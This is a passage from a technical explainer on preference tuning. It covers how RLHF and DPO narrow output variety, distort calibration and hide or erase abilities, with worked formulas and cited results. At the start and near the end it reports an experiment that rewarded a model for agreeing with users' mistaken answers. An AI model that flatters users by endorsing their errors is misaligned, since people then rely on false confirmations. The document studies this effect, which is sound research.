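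Sahoo estimates that 5,000 to 10,000 questions would be enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.006. The error bars suggest a number closer to 75,000, unless comparing the models question by question removes most of the noise. Stronger training, such as SFT on replies that agree with the user's mistake, would be a more practical way to get a clear answer.

The test also measured a different kind of confidence from the one the reward encouraged. Training rewarded agreement and confident words in conversation, while the ECE was calculated from the model's probabilities for the letters A to D, with no user suggesting an answer. A model could learn to say "definitely" to a mistaken user without changing those probabilities much. A more direct test would be to suggest a wrong answer, ask the model how sure it is, and compare its stated confidence before and after tuning.

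## Checking whether the training objective concentrates probability

A tuned model can lose variety even if its reward has no bias towards confidence or anything else. At common settings, the exact solution to the RLHF objective puts nearly all the probability on a few answers. If this causes mode collapse, more thorough training won't help, because it only brings the model closer to that solution. The developer would have to change the objective or its settings.

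### Solving the objective

For a single prompt x, the objective is an average over the answers the model might write:

Σ π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, find the solution by rearranging this sum. The reward r is the same as β · log exp(r/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

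−β · Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ] )

The part in square brackets is almost a set of probabilities, except that over all answers it adds up to some number Z instead of 1. Dividing by Z fixes this and gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

With π* in place of the square brackets, the whole objective becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z depends only on the reference model, the reward and β, so training can't change it. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The objective is therefore highest when the tuned model's probabilities equal π*.

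With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty's weight, then rescales the results to sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats this as a belief update, with the reference model's probabilities as the starting point and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, the highest-scoring answers would get all the probability.

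### How small differences in reward become large odds

Dividing the solution for one answer, a, by the solution for another, b, removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ] · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

Suppose an SFT model is equally likely to suggest a museum or a picnic for a day out, and the reward model scores the museum 0.5 higher. With β at 0.1, the last term is exp(0.5/0.1) = exp(5), so the museum becomes about 148 times as likely as the picnic. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge would prefer the museum only 62 per cent of the time with a gap of 0.5. If the two scores were equal, the last term would be 1 and the odds would stay even.

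| Difference in reward | Odds at β = 1 | Odds at β = 0.1 | Odds at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 148 to 1 | 5 × 10²¹ to 1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the usual settings specify a target with a single peak. They describe a β of 0.001 as common, and at that value a reward difference of 0.1 gives odds of more than 10⁴³ to 1.

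Rewarding all correct answers equally, as in RLVR, doesn't guarantee variety either. If the reference model is 15 times as likely to write one correct answer as another, the optimal policy keeps that ratio at every value of the KL penalty coefficient β.

When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which answer ends up more likely. In one of the paper's examples, a familiar answer has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one has a reward of 1.0, but the reference model is about 6.7 times as likely to write the familiar one. The two end up equally likely only when β is about 0.132. At 0.15 the familiar answer is slightly more likely, at 0.10 the rarer one is 1.8 times as likely as the familiar one, and at 0.01 it is about 10 billion times as likely. A developer who wants the model to give both answers has only a narrow range of β values to choose from.

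A language model can represent a distribution with many peaks, so the outcome depends on whether the training target has them. A common explanation instead blames the direction of the KL penalty, and researchers often describe the usual direction, reverse KL, as "mode-seeking". GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition holds for models too simple to match their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. Switching to forward KL, which averages over the reference model's answers instead, changes the formula for the target but often leaves it with one peak.

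### Preference collapse

The same formula affects how a model represents people who disagree. In the extreme case, a tuned model almost entirely disregards a minority preference. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer apples to oranges and the reward model has learned this exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the solution's odds of choosing apples over oranges are the reference model's odds multiplied by (70/30) to the power 1/β. If the reference model favours neither, a β of 1 reproduces the 70–30 split, a β of 0.39 gives 90–10, and a β of 0.1 gives about 4,800 to 1.

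Even a β of 1 works only if the reference model is neutral, because the penalty passes on that model's bias. If the reference model chose oranges 90 per cent of the time, the solution would choose apples only 21 per cent of the time, although most people prefer apples.

A perfect reward model would not remove the problem, since the example already assumes one. Xiao and colleagues prove that replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same broad family doesn't remove it either. Stopping training early can leave the model further from the biased solution, but training still moves the model towards it.

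To fix this, they replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability. The model's optimal probabilities are then proportional to exp(r), which matches the split in people's preferences. They apply the bonus only to answers that resemble natural language. With this method, the divergence between the tuned model and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, an older open model.

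Those figures measure what the new objective was designed to improve, so they don't show that users would like the answers better. Matching preferences also makes more sense for tastes and opinions than for facts. If 80 per cent of judges prefer the correct answer to a medical question, a model that matches that split will give the wrong answer one time in five.

### When the optimum is to blame

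To attribute concentrated probability to the objective, a researcher has to show that the objective's optimal solution is itself concentrated and that training moved the model towards it. GX-Chen and colleagues did this in a small simulation with 100 tokens and known rewards. At a low β, training concentrated probability on the highest-reward token. At a high β, it spread probability over more of the high-reward tokens but also gave more to the low-reward ones. A better training algorithm would have produced the same trade-off.

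Their best-known test on a language model is harder to interpret. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured.

But equal rewards should leave the odds between 1 and 2 unchanged, so the solution can't explain a complete collapse unless the starting model almost always chose 1. It is even less able to explain the runs that ended on 2. Imperfect optimisation is a more likely cause. If a model happens to write 1 more often in a batch, training reinforces 1 more often, and a weak penalty does little to reverse the drift.

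One proposed remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), gives rarer good answers a bonus that cancels the reference model's preference for the common ones. In many runs with MARA, the model produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

Ordinary chat training reduced variety much less. GX-Chen and colleagues tuned Qwen3-1.7B, an already post-trained model, on real users' prompts and counted the distinct ideas in ten answers. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 after it, depending on the algorithm, with standard errors of about 0.25. MARA raised it to 4.14 or 4.62. The drop may have been small because training stopped far from the objective's optimum, or because earlier post-training had already removed most of the variety.

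*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) starts from the same formula but concludes the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It argues that exp(r/β) is never zero, so every answer the reference model could write keeps some probability. This is correct, but a user will never see an answer with odds of 10⁴³ to 1 against it. The two papers use the same mathematics but define collapse differently. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty more usefully, as a force that opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning.

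A developer can check a particular model directly. For two answers to the same prompt, the solution requires that

β · ( log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − log[π(b)/π_ref(b)] ) = r(a) − r(b)

All of these quantities are available during RLHF. If the odds have moved about as far as the rewards justify over many pairs, the model has reached the objective's solution, and the objective causes its lack of variety. If the odds have moved much further than that, or in the wrong direction, the problem is in the optimisation. Repeating the run with a different random seed also helps, because the solution is the same for every seed.

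The check doesn't work when a developer drops the KL penalty, as the Olmo team did for RLVR. Without the penalty, any mixture of correct answers earns the same reward, so the objective doesn't determine how many of them the model keeps producing.

### Annotators who favour familiar text

The formula leaves the odds between equally good answers unchanged, so it can't by itself explain why a model would tell the same joke every time when it can produce many others that are just as good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that annotators break the tie by favouring familiar text. They call this typicality bias and cite psychological findings that people tend to like things they have seen before and trust text that is easy to read.

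A base model gives familiar text a high probability, so they use its log-probability as a measure of familiarity. The reward becomes

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

where r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. They also include a noise term, which is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels out. Putting this reward into the solution gives

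π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(x, y)/β )

Suppose a reference model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is twice β, the power is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which rescale to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The most familiar joke gains probability even though it is no better than the others. A perfectly trained reward model would have the same effect, because the bias is in the judgments it learns from.

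To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more familiar answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5.

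Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and the clearer one may be both more helpful and more probable. Some of the measured bias could therefore be a reasonable preference for better writing.

The estimate also can't be substituted directly into the formula, because it uses the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the per-token figure is an average, an α of 0.57 corresponds to about 0.003 for a 200-token answer. With β at 0.1, the power would be about 1.03 for that answer and 1.3 for a 20-token joke, instead of the 6.7 that direct substitution gives. Even a power of 1.03 has some effect on long answers, whose total log-probabilities can differ by dozens of units, but the bias may be much weaker than the worked example suggests.

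### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of asking for one. They call this verbalized sampling. They tested it on poems, stories and jokes with a range of commercial and open models. The scores in the table are averages over the models, and a score of 100 would mean the answers had nothing in common.

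| Variety of meaning | One answer at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and *Verbalized Sampling* reports that it recovered 66.8 per cent of the base model's variety. Human judges rated pairs of jokes 1.83 with ordinary prompts and 3.01 with verbalized sampling, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

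Most of the gain came from asking for several answers, not from asking for their probabilities. Asking for a plain list produced about 60 per cent of the improvement on stories, two thirds on poems and nearly 90 per cent on jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities had no consistent advantage over simply asking for all the answers. When models could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, asking for probabilities raised the share of possible answers found by Llama 8B from 92.4 to 93.8 per cent, but lowered GPT-4o's share from 92.8 to 87.2 per cent.

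The remedy's success is also weak evidence that typicality bias made the single answers alike. Lists rarely repeat an item, so asking for a list would increase variety whatever the cause.

### When DPO lowers the probability of the preferred answer

DPO has the same solution as RLHF in principle, but its loss depends only on how the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. Both probabilities can therefore fall while the loss decreases. Suppose each starts at 0.4, and training lowers the preferred answer to 0.2 and the rejected one to 0.02. The preferred answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss has decreased. But the total probability of all other answers has risen from 0.2 to 0.78, and nobody has judged their quality.

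Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to answers that mean the same thing. In their simplest experiments, which trained a model on one prompt with one-word answers, the probability often moved to answers with different meanings. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

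This happens because a model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and scores each possible next token by comparing that token's vector with the hidden state. DPO pushes the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share, and the remainder can point towards "Yes".

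Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two assistants to refuse more unsafe requests. The models already refused most of them, so both answers were refusals in over 70 per cent of the preference pairs. Training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so the drop wasn't a trade-off with helpfulness.

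One solution was to remove pairs whose answers were too alike. The similarity score was the inner product of the two answers' summed hidden states, minus the squared norm of the preferred answer's sum. Pairs with higher scores caused more displacement, while the number of differences in wording didn't predict it. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less.

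Likelihood displacement arises because the loss compares two answers at a time and places no direct limit on the rest. It isn't a property of π*, and it differs from mode collapse because the probability may spread over many answers.

### A shift that ranking accuracy misses

*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, October 2026) describes a more extreme failure. The researchers trained the Llama-2-7B base model to rank lists of four driving decisions from best to worst. On 600 new lists, it put the best decision first 99.5 per cent of the time, but when asked to write, it repeated the meaningless token "textt" in almost every sample. When trained with the same loss, 14 of 17 base models collapsed within six times the original amount of training.

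The collapse came from a shift in the model's hidden states that was nearly the same for every prompt and position, and for both good and bad answers. In four collapsing runs, the shift lowered the log-probability of both kinds of answer by 15 to 65 per token, but changed the gap between them by at most 2.7 on average. A fall of 15 divides a probability by about 3 million. The loss depends on the gap, so it did almost nothing to stop the shift from growing. Eventually the shift raised one token's score above the scores of all the words the model would normally have chosen.

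Li and colleagues tested this explanation by manipulating the shift. Adding it to an untrained base model caused the same collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect from the collapsed model's token scores reduced the share of broken samples from 100 per cent to zero.

Ordinary DPO avoided the collapse because its loss stops encouraging a wider gap between good and bad answers much earlier than Li and colleagues' loss does. Their loss averages log-probability over the tokens of an answer and, at their setting, keeps widening the gap until it reaches about 42 per token. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole answer, so it reaches its limit at about 0.3 per token. SimPO, a published variant of DPO that uses averages and no reference model, falls in between.

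| Loss and starting model | Gap per token | Training | Broken samples | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, Llama-2-7B base | 42 | 1× | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO (all weights), Llama-2-7B base | 2.4 | 3× | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 3.0 | 3× | 0% | 34% |
| DPO, Llama-2-7B base | 0.3 | 3× | 1% | 66% |

Of the failures, the SimPO run that started from an SFT model is the closest to normal practice. It didn't collapse, but its answers got worse with longer training, and its win rate fell from the 63 per cent it had reached after a third as much training. Across 17 runs on general chat data, the models that ranked new answers most accurately tended to write the worst ones, as scored by two separate reward models (correlations of −0.78 and −0.79). Developers who judge preference tuning by ranking accuracy alone could easily choose a damaged model.

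The shift can also give an early warning of collapse. In seven of nine models that the researchers followed closely, the token that eventually took over was among the eight that the shift raised most before the collapse, in one case 1,200 steps earlier. Penalizing the shift during training prevented collapse in four base models at up to three times the original amount of training, with little drop in ranking accuracy. Most of these experiments started from base models and used a single random seed, so they are better evidence about unusual losses than about the typical assistant.

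### Which losses the objective can explain

The preference-tuning objective can't explain variety lost during SFT, which uses no reward or KL penalty. Most of the variety lost in Olmo 3 Think was lost during SFT, so the objective can't be the cause there. Skobelev and colleagues show that SFT on too few examples can increase or decrease variety. More examples from the same source reduce that error but don't remove the concentration in π*, so adding data is one way to tell the two causes apart.

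The best candidates for this effect are losses at the preference stage, such as the drop in variety when Olmo 3 Instruct was trained with DPO and the more predictable play of the Tülu models. The tuned models often chose the number 7, which was already the base models' most common choice. This fits typicality bias particularly well, because no number is a better random choice than another. But neither study varied β or measured the reward, and the preference data could have had the same effect in other ways.

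DPO also made Instruct's answers to GSM8K more varied, so the objective does not always reduce variety. Under its formula, a higher reward for answers that the reference model rarely wrote can even out the probabilities.

Typicality bias might also explain some overconfidence. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature, so a higher temperature can undo it. In Anthropic's 2022 experiment, a temperature of 2.5 largely restored the calibration of RLHF models, as we would expect if tuning had raised the probabilities to a power of about 2.5. But a reward that favoured confident answers could also produce much the same pattern.

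The formula describes only prompts like those used for tuning, so it doesn't explain why a model tuned on chat would get worse at translating French or solving competition problems.

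## Checking whether an ability is lost or only hidden

A model that translates French worse after chat tuning may have lost some of that ability, or it may still have the ability but fail to use it. Distribution narrowing might explain the lower score, but the score doesn't show which of these happened, and the right remedy depends on that.

### Three outcomes and a test for each

| Outcome | Test | Result that points to it |
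|---|---|---|
| The model has lost the ability | Retrain it on a few examples | It needs about as many examples as a model that never had the ability |
| The ability remains inside the model but no longer reaches the answer | Train a simple classifier on the model's internal states | The classifier finds the information, but the answers don't reflect it |
| The ability appears only under a different prompt or setting | Change the prompt, or rescale the probabilities | The score recovers with the same weights |

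Researchers should run each test on the checkpoints from before and after tuning. If a new prompt helps both equally, it hasn't undone any effect of tuning. Averaging the weights of the two checkpoints doesn't count as a test, because it partly restores the old weights.

Earlier work gives some reason to expect hidden abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which a little retraining revived forgotten abilities. It also cites a proposal by Kotha and colleagues that a model often seems to forget because it misidentifies the task, so a well-chosen prompt can bring the ability back.

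### Narrow training and distance from the starting model

Chen and colleagues trained small, already post-trained models on one task at a time and measured the effect on other tasks. In one task, Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target number. Supervised fine-tuning on Countdown raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on that task by 25.5 points but lowered its average on the other tasks by 36.4. Its win rate on the chat test AlpacaEval fell from 41.6 per cent to zero, but that score alone can't show whether the model had forgotten how to chat or was treating every request as an arithmetic puzzle.

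RLVR on the same task raised the Countdown score by 60.4 points and did no measurable harm elsewhere, so a narrow set of prompts isn't enough to cause forgetting. Chen and colleagues think the source of the answers matters more. In SFT the model learned from answers written by a larger model, while in RLVR it learned from answers it had just written. When they had the model write new SFT examples before each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing. Removing the KL penalty from RLVR mostly made no difference.

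Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that forgetting depends on how far a model has moved from its starting point. They measure this distance on the new task alone:

E[KL(π₀ ‖ π)]

- π₀ is the model before training and π is the model after it.
- E is the average over prompts from the new task.

Unlike the usual KL penalty, this measure of distance averages over the starting model's answers. Distance accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network, and 71 per cent in language models trained on mathematics, science or tool use. The image task had many equally correct sets of labels, and Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which set would move the network least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that distance matters more than the training method.

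Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between distance and forgetting, so a straight line would account for about 27 per cent of the variation. In their published figures for two small models, RLVR moved the models much less than SFT did and caused much less forgetting, consistent with the rule. But in four of six comparisons between SFT on the model's own correct answers and SFT on a larger model's, the run that moved the model further caused less forgetting. Distances on different tasks aren't comparable either. SFT on Countdown moved Llama-3.2-1B more than 20 times as far as SFT on MMLU questions, yet caused less forgetting.

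A large distance is therefore a useful warning when a developer compares runs on the same task, but it can't replace testing the abilities themselves. Neither study used preference judgments. In the closest experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model with SimPO, a variant of DPO, on right and wrong science answers prepared in advance. The model's trade-off between learning and forgetting resembled that of SFT. This suggests that DPO on other models' answers may carry more risk than RLHF on a model's own answers, though nobody in this dispute has tested that directly.

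### Information that the answers don't use

In *Represented but misread* (November 2026), Jochen Laubrock of the University of Potsdam examined the internals of six base models and their post-trained versions, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. He asked the models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

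He used probes to find out what information the models contained. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of a text, in this case who wrote it, from the numbers inside a model as it processes that text. He then tested each probe on texts it wasn't trained on.

He scored the answers with d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of sensitivity from psychology. It shows how well a model's preference for the answer "AI" separates AI texts from human ones, regardless of how strong that preference must be before the model answers "AI". If we pick one text of each kind at random, the AI text gets the higher "AI" score half the time when d′ is 0, 76 per cent of the time when it is 1, and 24 per cent of the time when it is −1.

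The probes had a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. The d′ of the models' own answers was mostly near zero and often negative. A general bias towards answering "human" can't make d′ negative, because it would lower the "AI" score of every text equally. On the chats, most of the tuned models treated long words and a formal style as signs of AI, but the AI messages in this set were less formal than the students' messages.

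Post-training lowered sensitivity (d′) by 0.34 on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.56. A drop of that size would take a model from 60 per cent in the random-pair test down to chance. With identical prompts, sensitivity fell in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version. The average drop over three wordings of the prompt was similar, at 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a drop with all three. Users might not notice the change, since many models gave the same answer to nearly every text both before and after tuning.

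In the three families with checkpoints for each stage, most of the losses appeared at SFT. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2's sensitivity fell from −0.12 to −0.50 after SFT and was −0.46 after DPO. Apertus's fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after SFT and then hardly changed. One exception was OLMo 3 Instruct on the chats, where sensitivity fell only at the preference stage, from −0.09 to −0.30.

Better prompts helped but didn't undo the loss. With 16 labeled examples in the prompt, d′ rose reliably in 12 of 17 tests, in both base and tuned models. The tuned model still scored lower than its base version in all five pairs Laubrock compared.

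He then copied internal states from one checkpoint into another. In Apertus, copying the base model's states for the text into the SFT version at layer 16 of 32 left the SFT version's d′ near zero. Copying the base model's states for the question that followed the text raised it to 0.41, almost the base model's own score. At that layer, the two checkpoints held much the same information about the text but used it differently when processing the question.

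So the second outcome fits this case best, with two reservations. First, in four of the six families, probes at the point where the model forms its answer also got worse on at least one set of texts, so some information was harder to recover there. Second, a probe shows only that information is available, not that the model used it. Classifiers that only counted words did at least as well as the probes, so the probes may have been picking up ordinary differences in vocabulary.

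### When post-training repairs the answers

Laubrock repeated the experiment with true and false statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true from false almost perfectly in every model. The table shows the d′ of the answers, which could be at most 4.54.

| Model | Base | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
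| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | Not released | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | Not released | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | Not released | 4.54 |

The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus contained the right information but used it poorly, and SFT fixed their answers. Before SFT, they seem to have answered based on whether the city and country matched, ignoring the word "not". The Gemma models improved similarly, but their base versions rarely answered "True" or "False", so their base scores are less reliable.

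The SFT data may explain why one judgment improved and the other got worse. OLMo 2's data included 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, and a keyword search found no requests to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. This is consistent with distribution narrowing, but the search can't show which examples caused either change.

### What retraining can and can't prove

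Laubrock also trained the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 news articles labeled as human or AI. The table gives the d′ of the answers on four sets of texts.

| Added examples | New articles of the same kind | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
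| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |

Training with correct labels greatly improved results on three sets but worsened them on the chats. The run with random labels shows that practice with the question and the answer format didn't cause these changes. Probe results on the text itself hardly changed, so training mainly altered how the model used what it already represented.

Such quick learning does not prove that the ability was there all along, because some tasks are easy to learn. A word-counting classifier, which starts with no knowledge of language, separated the textbook summaries almost perfectly after training on about 200 of them. The individual chats provide better evidence. On these, the retrained model's answers had a correlation of 0.68 with a news probe fitted to the original base model, but only 0.32 and 0.43 with two classifiers based on words and characters. The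 training had apparently drawn on features that the base model already represented.

This experiment started from the base model, so it doesn't show whether retraining would restore what the official post-training had damaged. Training on the 20,000 conversations also didn't reproduce the official model's decline, so its cause is still unknown. A proper test for erasure would train the damaged checkpoint and a model that never had the ability on the same examples, then compare them. The amount of training also matters, since Spectrum Tuning needed about 39,000 sequences to reverse the rise in loss on in-context tasks, which is enough to teach a model something new.

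### Rescaling confidence with one number

For calibration, the simplest test is temperature scaling. It divides the scores a model gives to the possible answers by a single number before turning them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ exp(z_j / τ)

- z_i is the model's score for answer i, and p_i is the resulting probability.
- τ is the temperature. A value above 1 lowers confidence and a value below 1 raises it.

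A developer chooses the τ that gives the lowest prediction loss on questions with known answers. On yes-or-no questions, a τ of 2.5 lowers confidences of 99, 95 and 80 per cent to 86, 76 and 64 per cent. The order of the confidences and the model's preferred answers stay the same. If one value of τ restores calibration, tuning has probably exaggerated the model's confidence while preserving its ranking of more and less certain answers.

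A low ECE after rescaling isn't quite enough to show that the ability is only hidden, so the researcher should also check whether right answers still tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

The most encouraging result for preference-tuned models is still from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which found that a single temperature τ could correct calibration on several tests. The paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that a temperature can't correct.

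Later work found that one temperature often isn't enough. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, report that a temperature fitted in one domain doesn't carry over to others, and they propose changing the model's weights during training instead. Suppose a tuned model is 95 per cent confident in both history and law, but is right 90 per cent of the time in history and 60 per cent in law, so that no single temperature can correct both. *Thermometer* (2024) describes a method that predicts a separate temperature for each task. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, its calibration improved as it was trained on more of the other subjects.

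A tuned model that needs several temperatures may have needed them before tuning. To check, a researcher can fit a temperature for each subject before and after tuning. If the base model's values are all close to 1 and the tuned model's vary widely, tuning has distorted the model's confidence in one subject relative to another.

Temperature scaling can also fail within a single kind of task. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) compared models' probabilities with the spread of people's answers in opinion surveys. Rescaling lowered GPT-4's calibration error from 0.28 to 0.07, but Llama 3 70B Instruct's only from 0.13 to 0.11. The researchers fitted the temperatures using the true survey results, so this was close to a best case for temperature scaling. Most of Llama's remaining error must come from putting probability on the wrong answers rather than from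 general overconfidence. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), temperature scaling alone usually matched the target distributions less closely than a method that combined two distributions from the same model.

More flexible corrections are less useful as a test. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) describes matrix scaling, which mixes the scores of different answers and can change which one ranks first. For four options, it has 20 adjustable numbers. Sahoo applied it to the model rewarded for agreeing with wrong answers and lowered its ECE from 0.107 to 0.042. The control model ended at 0.037, and Sahoo treats the difference as lasting damage from the reward. But the untouched starting model ended higher than both, at 0.060, so the remaining error isn't evidence of damage. The correction also raised accuracy by up to 3 points, so it must have changed some answers.

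Rescaling can't repair the authorship judgments either. After post-training, Laubrock's models had much more extreme preferences between the two answers. Dividing every preference by the same temperature could shrink them, but it would leave the order of the texts unchanged, so d′ would stay the same.

### Recalling facts with a better prompt

Models can recall some knowledge they appear to lack when they search for it step by step. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tested models on facts such as the meaning of medical code 57.95, which refers to replacing a urinary catheter. A model can try to recall this directly, or first recall the chapter and then the group of codes around it. The table gives accuracy on medical codes for four versions of Qwen2.5-32B.

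| Version | Direct answer | Free reasoning | Told to work through the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.1% | 33.2% | 40.4% |
| Instruction-tuned | 37.9% | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| SFT on another model's reasoning | 37.5% | 38.0% | 44.7% |
| Reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 51.3% | 50.5% |

The reasoning model did better than its base model with every prompt, which counts against the idea that reinforcement learning necessarily reduces factual recall. The prompt that named the hierarchy closed much of the gap, so some of the base model's errors came from failing to retrieve facts it had stored. In the larger DeepSeek family, the same prompt reduced the reasoning model's lead over the instruction-tuned model from 23.7 points to 7.5. Most of the study's comparisons, like this one, are between two released post-trained models, so they don't isolate the effect of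 reinforcement learning.

In a controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on rare facts that it couldn't recall, then tested it on other facts that were common in pretraining text but that it had also failed to recall. Reinforcement learning recovered 10.1 per cent of the test facts and SFT only 0.96 per cent. These facts weren't in the training set, so the model must have become better at recalling knowledge it already had. Poor recall after post-training therefore doesn't prove that knowledge has been erased. The experiment doesn't show that preference tuning leaves recall intact, however, because the model still couldn't recall most of the test facts and the training rewarded correct answers instead of preferred ones.

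### Whether a prompt can bring variety back

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that lost variety can't be recovered when the model is used, because the loss "resides in the learned weights". But verbalized sampling has recovered part of the lost variety elsewhere, which seems to contradict their conclusion.

A model's weights determine how it responds to every prompt, so a different prompt may still recover an ability after the weights change. Karouzos and colleagues showed only that switching off written reasoning usually fails to do this, and other prompts might work. If a tuned model tells the same joke every time someone asks for one but can list five good ones when asked, tuning hid the other four rather than erasing them.

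The prompting results don't settle the question for Olmo 3, though. They come mostly from other models, and asking for a list would add variety even in a model that had lost nothing. Some of the extra answers may also differ from the ones that tuning removed. A researcher could ask each Olmo 3 checkpoint for lists of the same length, count the distinct good answers, and check how many of the base model's ideas the tuned model still produces. Olmo 3 Think would be an especially useful case because its SFT data were so narrow. If its lists still lacked many of the base model's good ideas, the researcher could retrain it briefly on more varied examples and see whether ideas missing from those examples came back too.

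## Comparing a new version with the old one

Two versions of a model rarely get the same score, even when neither is better. A developer who tests every new version therefore has to work out which differences are real. The same statistical methods apply to any two versions, including the checkpoints just before and after preference fine-tuning.

### Gained and lost answers

Suppose a test has 1,000 items. The old version answers 80 per cent of them correctly and the new version 81 per cent.

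| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 750 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 140 |

The average has risen by one point, yet 50 of the 800 previously correct answers, or 6.25 per cent, are now wrong. Researchers call each newly wrong answer a negative flip, and they call the percentage the negative flip rate. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), researchers also use this rate to measure harm from preference tuning.

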